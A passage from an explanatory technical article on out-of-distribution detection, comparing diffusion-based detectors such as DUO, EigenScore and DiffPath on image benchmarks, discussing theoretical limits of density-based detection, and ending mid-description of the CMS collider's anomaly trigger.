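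To measure the two terms on real images, Javid and colleagues used a denoiser trained on SVHN as a stand-in for $D_q$. House numbers were easier for that network to denoise than CIFAR photographs were for the network trained on CIFAR, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the difference. The sum of the two estimated terms was within 8.3% of the observed gap at every noise level tested, and within 1.3% at the lower levels, so the trained networks behaved much like the ideal denoisers in the formula.

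DDPM-OOD, another reconstruction method, does not reverse on this pair, scoring 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It uses many denoising steps and several starting noise levels, whereas DUO computes its error from a single step at fairly low noise. But DDPM-OOD does reverse with a network trained on ImageNet, scoring 0.208 against SVHN.

### A foreign point between two training points

The same paper gives an example where the OOD data are no simpler than the training data along most directions, but lie between two clusters of it. The ID data fill two parallel sheets, and the OOD data fill the plane halfway between them. Variation along the sheets is the same for both and cancels, leaving a one-dimensional problem. ID points are at $+1$ and $-1$ with equal probability, and the OOD point is at 0.

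Given a noisy value $x_t = x + \sigma\varepsilon$, the denoiser weighs how likely each ID point is to lie behind it. The odds of $+1$ against $-1$ are $e^{2x_t/\sigma^2}$, so the average of the two is

$$D_p(x_t) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x_t}{\sigma^2}\right) .$$

Under heavy noise, the denoiser's output $D_p$ is close to 0 for nearly every $x_t$, because it is hard to tell from the noisy value which side it came from. An output of 0 is off by 1 for both ID points but correct for the OOD point. The table gives the average squared error at three noise levels and the posterior variance, here $1 - D_p^2$, which is the denoiser's remaining uncertainty about the clean value.

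| Noise $\sigma$ | Error, ID | Error, OOD | Variance, ID | Variance, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$ the denoiser usually distinguishes the two sides, and the OOD point has the larger error, as it should. At $\sigma = 1$ the order is reversed, and at $\sigma = 3$ the OOD error is a tenth of the ID error. The decomposition gives the same result. A denoiser for the OOD point would always return 0 and make no error, so at $\sigma = 3$ the bracket is $0 - 0.90$, the mismatch is 0.09 and the gap is $-0.81$.

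The posterior variance is higher for the OOD point than for the ID points at every noise level, because a noisy value near 0 could have come from either side and the OOD point produces such values more often. The difference nearly vanishes under heavy noise, so detectors based on this uncertainty need low or moderate noise.

Variance alone can also fail. It works in the example because the OOD point lies exactly where the denoiser is most uncertain. If the point were at $+3$ instead, the denoiser at $\sigma = 1$ would almost always return a value near $+1$, and the average variance would be 0.05, far below the 0.45 of the ID points. The reconstruction error would then be about 4.1, large enough to detect the point easily. Which measure works therefore depends on where the OOD data lie, which is not known in advance.

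### Covariance, paths and inner features

EigenScore measures the posterior variance on real images, where it becomes a covariance matrix with a row and column for every pixel value. The denoiser gives access to this matrix through an identity that Koichi Miyasawa published in 1961:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial D_p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} .$$

The matrix of derivatives on the right is the Jacobian, which describes how the denoised image responds to small changes in the noisy one. In the two-point example, $\sigma^2$ times the derivative of $\tanh(x_t/\sigma^2)$ is $1-\tanh^2(x_t/\sigma^2)$, the variance used in the table. Where two clean images are both plausible, a small change in the noisy image can change the denoised image a lot.

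Computing the full Jacobian would take a lot of computation, so Shoushtari and colleagues look only for the few directions with the largest variance. They nudge the noisy image along and against some direction, run the denoiser on both versions and subtract the outputs. The difference becomes the next direction. After a few rounds, the procedure converges to the direction with the strongest response, and the size of the response gives the largest eigenvalue of the covariance. Running it on several directions at once, while keeping them perpendicular, also gives the next eigenvalues. EigenScore adds up the largest eigenvalues at each noise level, standardizes each sum using training images and adds the standardized sums together.

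DiffPath, by Alvin Heng, Alexandre Thiery and Harold Soh (2024), measures the path between an image and noise instead. In the version that Rouzoumka and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

1. Add a little noise to the image and have the network estimate both the clean image and the noise.
2. Recombine the two estimates at the next higher noise level, and repeat for about ten levels.
3. At each level, reduce the estimated noise to one number, such as its mean square.
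4. Summarize these numbers, and their changes from level to level, in six statistics.
5. Fit a Gaussian to the six statistics of ID images, and flag an image whose statistics have low density under it.

The last step flags values that are too low or too high, much like the typicality test. DiffPath can use the same network for every ID dataset because only the final Gaussian has to describe the ID data.

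SCOPED, by Brett Barkley, Preston Culbertson and David Fridovich-Keil, compares the size of the score function with the curvature of the log-density, which is the rate at which the score function changes. For data from a smooth distribution, the average squared length of the score function equals the average curvature with its sign reversed. Under a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, for instance, the score function is $-x$, whose square averages 1, and the curvature is $-1$ everywhere. A mismatch can therefore indicate data from a different distribution. The calculation needs only two ordinary network evaluations and two involving the Jacobian.

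DUO combines the denoising error with a measure of sensitivity taken from inside the network. An example by Javid and colleagues shows why sensitivity can add information. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a network feature copies them, while OOD inputs are spread evenly between 2 and 2.5 and the feature computes $2(x-2)$. The feature's values are then spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both cases, so they cannot separate the datasets. But the feature's squared slope is 1 on the ID inputs and 4 on the OOD inputs, which separates them perfectly.

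On an image, DUO adds noise and then nudges the noisy version back and forth along 32 random directions. It records how the features of one inner layer respond, finds the three strongest patterns in the responses and adds up their strengths, which are again eigenvalues. It repeats this at three noise levels. The detection score is a weighted average,

$$S(x) = \gamma\, z_R(x) + (1-\gamma)\, z_J(x) ,$$

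where $z_R$ is the denoising error and $z_J$ the sensitivity, both standardized on 500 ID images.

Javid and colleagues had to choose the layer, the noise levels and the weight $\gamma$ without OOD data. As substitutes, they used ID images rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees or flipped upside down. They chose the layer whose sensitivity best separated these images from the originals, and set $\gamma$ based on how strongly the error and the sensitivity responded to them. They kept the three noise levels at which the sensitivity varied least among ordinary ID images. The weight on the error was 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for CelebA.

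Inner layers worked better than the output. With networks trained on CIFAR photographs, several inner layers responded more strongly to house numbers than to the photographs, while the output responded about equally to both or more weakly to the house numbers. Javid and colleagues suggest that later layers can weaken or cancel responses that are visible earlier. They prove this can happen in the two-sheet example, but the proof does not determine which layer of a trained network to use.

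### Results and cost

The table gives the average AUROC over the twelve pairs and the processing time per image on one A100 GPU where Javid and colleagues measured it.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Network evaluations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | – | – |
| Typicality test (Glow) | 0.701 | – | – |
| SCOPED | 0.756 | – | – |
| LMD | 0.771 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 10 | 0.29 |
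| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 197 | 0.28 |

DUO uses 197 evaluations, two for each of the 32 directions at each of three noise levels, plus five for the denoising error. These evaluations are independent, so the processor can run them in parallel. DiffPath needs only ten, but each depends on the result of the one before, so it takes about as long as DUO. EigenScore also runs in sequential rounds, which makes it more than thirty times slower than DUO.

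The results differ greatly between dataset pairs, which the averages do not show. The last three columns show DUO using the denoising error alone, the sensitivity alone, and both.

| Trained on → tested on | DDPM-OOD | EigenScore | Error | Sensitivity | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 0.944 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
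| CelebA → SVHN | 0.992 | 0.888 | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.880 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.944 | 0.810 | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.642 | 0.873 | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.642 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.427 | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.870 | 0.661 | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
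| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.996 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.996 |

About two thirds of DUO's lead over EigenScore comes from the three pairs in which house numbers are the OOD data. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, their AUROCs differ by 0.004, which is well within sampling error because each is computed from 500 ID and 500 OOD images. Both methods score far higher on this near-OOD pair than the likelihood-based tests, typicality (0.558) and density of states (0.504).

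CIFAR-100 is the hardest training set in every column of the table. It has a hundred classes, and many kinds of image resemble some of them. DUO's 0.544 against celebrity faces is hardly better than chance, although the denoising error alone would have given 0.697. The weight on the error, set to 0.32 using the rotated and flipped images, was too low for this pair and too high for house numbers. In a separate check, Javid and colleagues chose the layer and noise levels using real OOD images, and the average rose from 0.897 to 0.920. The result for CIFAR-100 against faces rose to 0.769, but the images used for that choice were celebrity faces.

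The ranking of the detectors changed again on larger images. With a network trained on human faces at 256 × 256 pixels, DUO separated human from animal faces with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.532 for EigenScore and 0.485 for LMD. With a network trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, DUO scored 0.952 against house numbers but 0.813 against photographs of textures, where a revised version of DiffPath scored 0.860.

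DiffPath also distinguished both CIFAR datasets from TinyImageNet almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.995, but it scored only 0.554 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet also contains photographs of everyday objects, but they are twice as wide and tall as CIFAR's and had to be shrunk. DiffPath may be responding to traces of the resizing rather than to what the pictures show.

Javid and colleagues also applied DUO to diffusion models that plan the movements of simulated robots. It identified random movements with an AUROC of at least 0.997. But when the training data were a mixed collection of movements and the test data resembled one part of it, the AUROC was between 0.513 and 0.579. This is close to a subpopulation shift, in which any one input could have come from the training data, so a detector that scores inputs one at a time has little evidence of the shift.

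### One network for every detector

Javid and colleagues ran this comparison and proposed the winning method. They followed EigenScore's protocol where they could, and Shirin Shoushtari is an author of both papers. Several older methods did much worse in this comparison than in their own papers. Rouzoumka and colleagues list published averages of 0.892 for SCOPED and 0.931 for DiffPath, compared with 0.756 and 0.784 here. The published averages may cover different pairs, but results also differ on single pairs. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the density-of-states method scored 0.752, compared with 0.973 in its original paper. The diffusion likelihood scored 0.545 on that pair, near chance, whereas Kamkari and colleagues had measured 0.064 with another diffusion model.

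The network is one possible reason. In DUO's comparison, most diffusion detectors used a network trained on the ID dataset, but DiffPath always used one trained on CelebA. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CelebA as the foreign data, DiffPath's network had therefore been trained on the foreign data, and its AUROC was 0.887, far above DUO's. With SVHN as the ID data and CelebA again as the foreign data, DiffPath's AUROC was 0.328. Neither result shows how DiffPath would perform with a network trained on the ID data.

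Rouzoumka and colleagues therefore gave every detector the same network and matched the noise levels. They used two common designs, improved diffusion and EDM, and trained versions of each on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA each served in turn as the ID data, with the other two, CIFAR-100 and a set of textures as the foreign data, again giving twelve pairs. The network had thus often not been trained on the ID dataset, and the detector used only a set of reference images to determine what counted as familiar.

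Their comparison included three detectors missing from DUO's table above. MSMA measures the length of the estimated noise at ten noise levels and fits a density to the ten numbers. GEPC, an earlier method by the same team, denoises flipped or rotated copies of an image, undoes the flips and rotations, and checks whether the results agree. CFS, the team's new method, runs the network once on a lightly noised image and takes the mean and standard deviation of every channel in two inner layers. Its detection score is the average squared distance of these numbers from their ID means, with each squared distance divided by the corresponding ID variance. The table gives average AUROCs for the four networks.

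| Detector | Evaluations | CIFAR-10, improved | CIFAR-10, EDM | CelebA, improved | CelebA, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| MSMA | 10 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| CFS | 1 | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 |

The choice of network can greatly change a detector's average. GEPC's average rose by 0.158 with a switch between two designs trained on the same photographs, and MSMA's fell by 0.091 with a switch between two trained on the same faces. But the five detectors ranked in the same order in all four columns, which suggests that how a detector uses the network also matters.

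DDPM-OOD depends most on having its own network. It was the third-best method in DUO's comparison, with an average of 0.817, but came last here. There is no reason to expect a network trained on animals and vehicles to restore house numbers better than photographs, even if the developer chooses house numbers as the ID data. So a shared network removes one unfair advantage but also gives reconstruction methods a disadvantage they would not have in normal use, where the developer can train the network on the ID data.

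The results also suggest that published averages are hard to reproduce under other conditions, even for a method's inventors. Rouzoumka and colleagues list GEPC's published average with a CelebA network as 0.910, but they measured at most 0.749 with the CelebA networks in their new comparison. DiffPath's average fell from 0.931 to between 0.776 and 0.829. Differences in the pairs may again account for part of the drop.

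Like DUO, CFS uses features from inner layers, but it uses their values rather than their sensitivity. A reference set of 100 ID images gave about the same AUROC as the full set. The noise level mattered far more, and the average AUROC fell to chance when images were heavily noised. For the EDM network trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the simple distance with a comparison to the nearest ID images raised the average from 0.916 to 0.950, which is evidence that the features contain more information than the simple distance extracts. Other researchers fit the diffusion model itself to the features of a separate encoder.

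It is unknown whether DUO would keep its lead in such a test. Rouzoumka and colleagues left out SCOPED because they could not obtain a controlled rerun, and EigenScore because it was much slower and did not run reliably with some of the public networks. DUO appeared later. On the networks that Javid and colleagues used, its average was 0.059 higher than EigenScore's, but switching networks changed the results of both GEPC and MSMA by more than that.

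## Whether a density can say that an input is foreign

Better networks and better statistics raised average scores on these benchmarks, but Li and colleagues argue that neither can fix a flaw most detectors share. A model trained only on ID data can measure how unusual an input is, how far its features lie from familiar ones, or how uncertain its label is. None of these is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, which also depends on what that distribution looks like.

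They mainly criticize detectors built on classifiers. A detector that flags low confidence will flag an in-distribution photograph that shows objects from two classes, and accept a foreign one that shares the features of a single class. When they trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. They also tested 14 pretrained models on three foreign datasets, using the probability of the most likely class as the detection score. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the detectors accepted 66.5% of the foreign images on average.

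A generative model avoids this confusion because it estimates the density of the ID data directly, but Li and colleagues argue that the density is not enough to tell whether an input is foreign.

### One density out of two

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of incoming inputs is foreign. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given input is foreign is

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)} ,$$

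which rises with the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. If one input in a hundred is foreign and the ratio is 10, the probability is about 9%. A density model estimates only $p_{\text{in}}$. An input with a very low ID density can still be ID if the foreign density there is lower still.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is a third Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean $\mu$ that the developer can choose. Setting $\mu = 0$ fits the ID data best, but the best detector has $\mu = -\infty$, which is the worst possible fit. The table gives the divergence of the model from the ID data and the AUROC for several values of $\mu$.

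| Model mean $\mu$ | Divergence (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 |

The model ranks inputs by their distance from $\mu$. With $\mu = 0$, it ranks −2 and 2 as equally foreign, although the true ratio, $e^{2x-2}$, is 7.4 at 2 and only 0.0025 at −2. Because the ratio grows with $x$, the best detector ranks inputs by $x$. A model centered far to the left does the same, since distance from its mean grows with $x$ for nearly all the data.

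A developer could exploit this only by knowing that the foreign data lie to the right. If those data were centered at −2 instead, the far-left model would score 0.079, while the model with $\mu = 0$ would again score 0.855. So a deliberately bad fit can beat the true density against one particular alternative, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know where foreign data will appear.

Detection without such knowledge also has a general limit. According to *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020), Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath showed in 2021 that no test can distinguish a given distribution from an unspecified alternative better than chance. This is because any detector that flags 5% of ID inputs will flag none of the OOD data if those data consist of ID inputs from the other 95%.

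This construction requires the OOD distribution to overlap with the ID distribution. Without overlap, a perfect model could detect every foreign input because its density would be zero. According to Le Lan and Dinh, the 2021 paper assumes that the two distributions do not overlap and therefore attributes the high likelihoods of house numbers to errors in the models. The impossibility result rules out a detector that works against every alternative, but it does not imply that detection must fail on a particular pair of datasets.

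A developer can try to supply the missing information by training on examples of foreign data. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Another approach is to train the classifier to be uncertain on a large set of outside images. This improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, but accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

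Without examples of foreign data, Bishop's rule amounts to assuming that such data are uniformly distributed, as the framework of Andi Zhang and Damon Wischik makes explicit. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that under this assumption the rule gives the highest possible AUROC. However, a density that is uniform over pixel values is not uniform over, say, a neural network's features, so the assumption depends on how the inputs are represented.

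### A perfect density made flat

Because stretching the space lowers the density, Le Lan and Dinh show, an invertible transformation can remove all the information that a density-based detector uses. In one dimension, replace each value $x$ with $z = F(x)$, the share of ID data below $x$. The slope of $F$ at $x$ is the density $p_x(x)$, so the change-of-variables formula gives

$$p_z(z) = \frac{p_x(x)}{F'(x)} = \frac{p_x(x)}{p_x(x)} = 1 .$$

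A standard Gaussian has density 0.399 at $x = 0$ and 0.00013 at $x = 4$. Its cumulative distribution function maps these points to $z = 0.5$ and $z = 0.99997$, which both have density 1. With more dimensions, the same method transforms each value in turn, given the values before it. The transformation loses no information, but a perfect model of the transformed data gives every input the same density. Bishop's rule then cannot rank the inputs, and the typicality test accepts all of them.

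Other transformations can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. Le Lan and Dinh prove that stretching a single coordinate can give every input any chosen density, as long as the chosen densities vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can even swap the densities of two points without changing the overall distribution. So even if we know that a flow turns ID images into a standard Gaussian, we cannot tell from this which of them end up near its center.

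A classifier with unlimited data should give a photograph the same label whether the file stores pixels or an invertible encoding of them. Le Lan and Dinh argue that anomaly detectors should meet the same requirement. A single density does not meet it, but the ratio of two densities does, because changing the encoding multiplies both densities at a given input by the same factor.

Their example in ordinary pixel coordinates has three kinds of pixel. Nearly all are close to black and spread over 1,000 units of color space. About one in a thousand is white, within a single unit, so white and black pixels have the same density of about 0.001. One in ten thousand is a particular dark gray, also within a single unit, with a density of 0.0001. A density-based detector flags the gray pixels and accepts the white ones, although white stands out to the eye. The detector's choice makes some sense because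 the gray pixels are rarer, but a person who expects it to flag white is measuring distance between colors differently.

The proofs show that detection isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that it will fail in practice, since nobody chooses coordinates to defeat a detector. Le Lan and Dinh respond that ordinary coordinates are also partly arbitrary, because they depend on the camera's sensor and on any later processing or shrinking of the image. Their proofs also assume that the ID density is positive everywhere. An input with zero density would still have zero density after any of these transformations, but they point out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere.

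The argument fits some image models better than others. Stored pixels take a finite number of values, and relabeling the images does not change the probability of one exact image. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their transformations do not apply directly to discrete data, though they note that the choice of categories is arbitrary too. PixelCNN can model probabilities of discrete pixel values, and it also assigned higher probability to house numbers than to its training photographs. The coordinates of a continuous density therefore cannot fully explain that result.

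Li and colleagues extend the objection to typicality, which also depends on what one chooses to measure. For example, under a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, a vector of all ones has a typical length, but the average of its values is 1, about 55 standard deviations from the expected 0.

### Worse fits that detect better

To test whether a better density model makes a better detector, Li and colleagues used features from a ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They modeled the features as a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A widely used detector rests on the same model. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features $h(x)$ to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$,

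$$d(x) = \min_c\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big) .$$

The log-density of each Gaussian is a constant minus half this squared distance, so the detector is close to Bishop's rule applied to features. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which ID features vary little. For example, a difference of 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance in a direction with standard deviation 0.1, but a difference of 4 adds only 4 in a direction with standard deviation 2.

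The team then gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. The fit to held-out ImageNet features worsened, but AUROC rose steadily. The foreign images came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes in the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

Their other experiments with Mahalanobis distance suggest a reason. Only a few directions in the feature space help separate a given foreign dataset from ImageNet, and the others add noise to the distance. When the team kept only the principal components that worked best for each foreign dataset, AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average across four networks. But with one network, the components chosen for ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and photographs of species. Without foreign data, a developer cannot tell which directions to keep.

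Results from other generative models were less regular. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP, an early normalizing flow, in several sizes on celebrity faces and tested it on CIFAR-10. The worst-fitting flows were poor detectors, but among the better-fitting ones, AUROC eventually fell as the fit improved. They also tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, using its denoising loss as the detection score. It detected photographs of species reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it often denoised accurately without having trained on them. This model works on compressed images, so avoiding raw pixels is not enough to make a loss reliable.

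Järve and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their own comparison. They fitted four density models to the features of a ResNet-18 classifier and concluded that better density estimators are better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The diffusion model was the most powerful of the four. Kernel density estimation places a small bump at every training point. The AUROCs are averages over near-OOD datasets.

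| Density model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.873 | 0.762 | 0.522 |
| One Gaussian, no correlations | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.709 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.629 | 0.636 | 0.649 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.596 | 0.553 | 0.507 |

The diffusion model was much better on the CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it scored far below a single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect the diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for that dataset, which would be consistent with their conclusion. But the single Gaussian also beat the more flexible mixture in all three columns. A better fit sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, so a developer cannot rely on it to choose a detector.

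### Densities on the features of an encoder

Li and colleagues suggest why a detailed density can be unhelpful. Suppose half the training pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half cats of ten breeds, with all breeds of each animal equally common. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives any dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat. This difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to detect other animals, and modeling only the categories "dog" and "cat" would be better. In general, the density should describe a representation that keeps only the differences that matter for the task.

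A pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a short vector of features, can provide such a representation. In an early example, Shao, Song and Ermon (*Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, 2020) fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that the classifier's errors tended to occur where the generative model assigned low probability.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the house-number problem. A diffusion model trained on features from a ResNet-18 CIFAR-10 classifier assigned higher likelihood to the photographs than to the house numbers, as Bishop's rule requires.

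They then used ImageNet as the ID data and compared encoders trained without labels. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images, while DINO and its successor DINOv2 learn to give similar features to different views of the same image. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four foreign datasets and for one of them, iNaturalist's photographs of species. The nearest-neighbor detector uses the distance in feature space to similar training images instead of a density.

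| Encoder | Trained on | Density, average | Nearest neighbors, average | Density, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.414 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.993 |

Changing the encoder raised the density's average AUROC by almost 0.3, while replacing the density with nearest neighbors changed it by less than 0.03. With MAE features, the reversal returned, and iNaturalist's photographs ranked as more familiar than ImageNet's own. The density model needs little extra computation once the features exist. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, which could then score 1,500 images per second.

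Nearest neighbors also did at least as well as the density in the experiments by Järve and colleagues. On the same ResNet-18 features, they scored 0.906 on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 and 0.816 for ImageNet-200, compared with 0.873 and 0.522 for the diffusion model's likelihood. A different score from the diffusion model, which compares the denoising losses for the classifier's five most likely classes, reached 0.809 on ImageNet-200.

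An encoder also determines which shifts are invisible. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained diffusion models on features from three encoders: DINOv2, a ResNet-50, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The method combines them as follows:

1. For each encoder, train one diffusion model on the raw features and another on standardized features.
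2. Convert each log-likelihood of a test image into its percentile among held-out ID images.
3. Take the lower of the encoder's two percentiles. For ID images, the lower of two independent percentiles averages 33 instead of 50, so convert the result into a percentile again.
4. Take the lowest percentile across the three encoders, and flag the image if it falls below a threshold.

The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, which is a covariate shift. Each single-encoder row uses one diffusion model, and the Mahalanobis row uses a ResNet-50 classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

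| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density on CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| Density on DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| Density on ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three combined | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| Nearest neighbors on DINOv2 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.957 | 0.830 | 0.981 |

DINOv2's features hardly change when an image is noisy or blurred. This helps with recognizing objects, but it means a density fitted to those features can barely detect the noise or blur. The combined detector is not this weak on any of the three shifts, though on each one some single encoder does better. Each added encoder also produces its own false alarms, so every encoder needs a stricter threshold, which makes it less sensitive.

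With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the combination scored 0.892 on CIFAR-10 but 0.806 on house numbers, because the densities on DINOv2 and ResNet-50 features gave many house numbers high likelihoods. Nearest neighbors on DINOv2 features scored higher on both, at 0.930 and 0.881. Mahalanobis distance, now with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, fell to 0.483 on CIFAR-10 and 0.282 on celebrity faces.

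These results do not refute the coordinate argument. Le Lan and Dinh note that it also applies to learned features, even ones that contain only task-relevant information, because those features can be stretched or compressed too. A detector that uses an encoder assumes that foreign images are evenly spread over the encoder's features rather than over pixel values. The experiments suggest that this assumption is often much closer to the truth, but its accuracy depends on what the encoder learned before the detector received any ID data.

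### What the encoder had already seen

Images that are foreign to a detector's ID data may have been used to train its encoder. Li and colleagues tested how well 54 pretrained classifiers separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, using the probability of the most likely class as the detection score. The best had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD photographs, so the foreign classes were missing only from their final training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their AUROC was much higher than that of similar models, although their accuracy on ImageNet was hardly different.

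Such exposure does not explain all of the improvement from using features. MAE and DINO have the same architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet images, but their averages differ by 0.234, so the training method must account for that gap. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the ResNet-18 features came from a network trained only on CIFAR-10, yet Järve and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.933 against house numbers for the diffusion model's likelihood. However, that network was trained with class labels, which a density model on pixels does not need.

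Outside data seem to matter more for near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, nearest neighbors scored 0.897 on that ResNet-18's features and 0.976 on DINOv2's. The figures come from different papers, and DINOv2 has a different architecture and training method, so outside data may explain only part of the difference. DINOv2's encoder was trained on 142 million images, which makes it hard to establish which kinds of image are new to it.

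Even with that much data, some foreign images remain hard to separate. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD features, which gives it information that no real detector would have. With features from the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was still below 0.95. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it. Practical detectors did worse than the linear classifier, but the team closed much of the gap by using the foreign data to choose which feature directions to include in the Mahalanobis distance.

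## Detectors in use at a particle collider, on robots and on medical scans

The benchmarks in the previous sections typically contain about as many foreign inputs as familiar ones, but in practice foreign inputs can be rare. In the earlier example, one input in 1,000 was foreign. The detector caught 95% of foreign inputs and wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones, so it raised about fifty false alarms for each foreign input it caught.

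Such a detector would look excellent on a benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.99 if the detection scores of both groups follow Gaussians of equal width. But for half of its alarms to be right, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% while its detection rate stayed the same. Whether a false-positive rate of 2% is good enough depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

### A trigger for unusual collisions at CERN

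At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a false alarm only wastes some storage. Bunches of protons cross inside the CMS detector 40 million times a second, far too often to record every crossing, which physicists call an event. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes how CMS selects events in two stages. The Level-1 trigger, which runs on programmable chips, passes on about 100,000 events a second, and a computer farm reduces these to about 1,000 for detailed analysis. CMS cannot recover the events it rejects. Physicists write the selection rules for signals they expect, so the first stage could discard an unexpected kind of event.

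CMS added AXOL1TL, a variational autoencoder, to its Level-1 trigger in 2024 to catch such events. Its developers trained it on zero-bias data, which CMS records without selecting events by their content. For each event, the network receives the momentum and direction of up to ten jets (sprays of particles), four electrons or photons and four muons, along with the missing momentum that undetected particles may have carried away.

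The usual detection score for an autoencoder is reconstruction error, which requires running the decoder after the encoder. The whole network must run within 50 nanoseconds, according to the Fast Machine Learning Foundation's *Anomaly Detection for New Physics at CMS Level 1 Trigger*. The developers therefore trained both halves but put only the encoder on the chip, which halves the network's size and latency, according to Quinnan (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in the CMS L1 Trigger with AXOL1TL*.

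The encoder describes each event by eight hidden variables, each with a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. During training, the loss includes the divergence of these Gaussians from standard ones:

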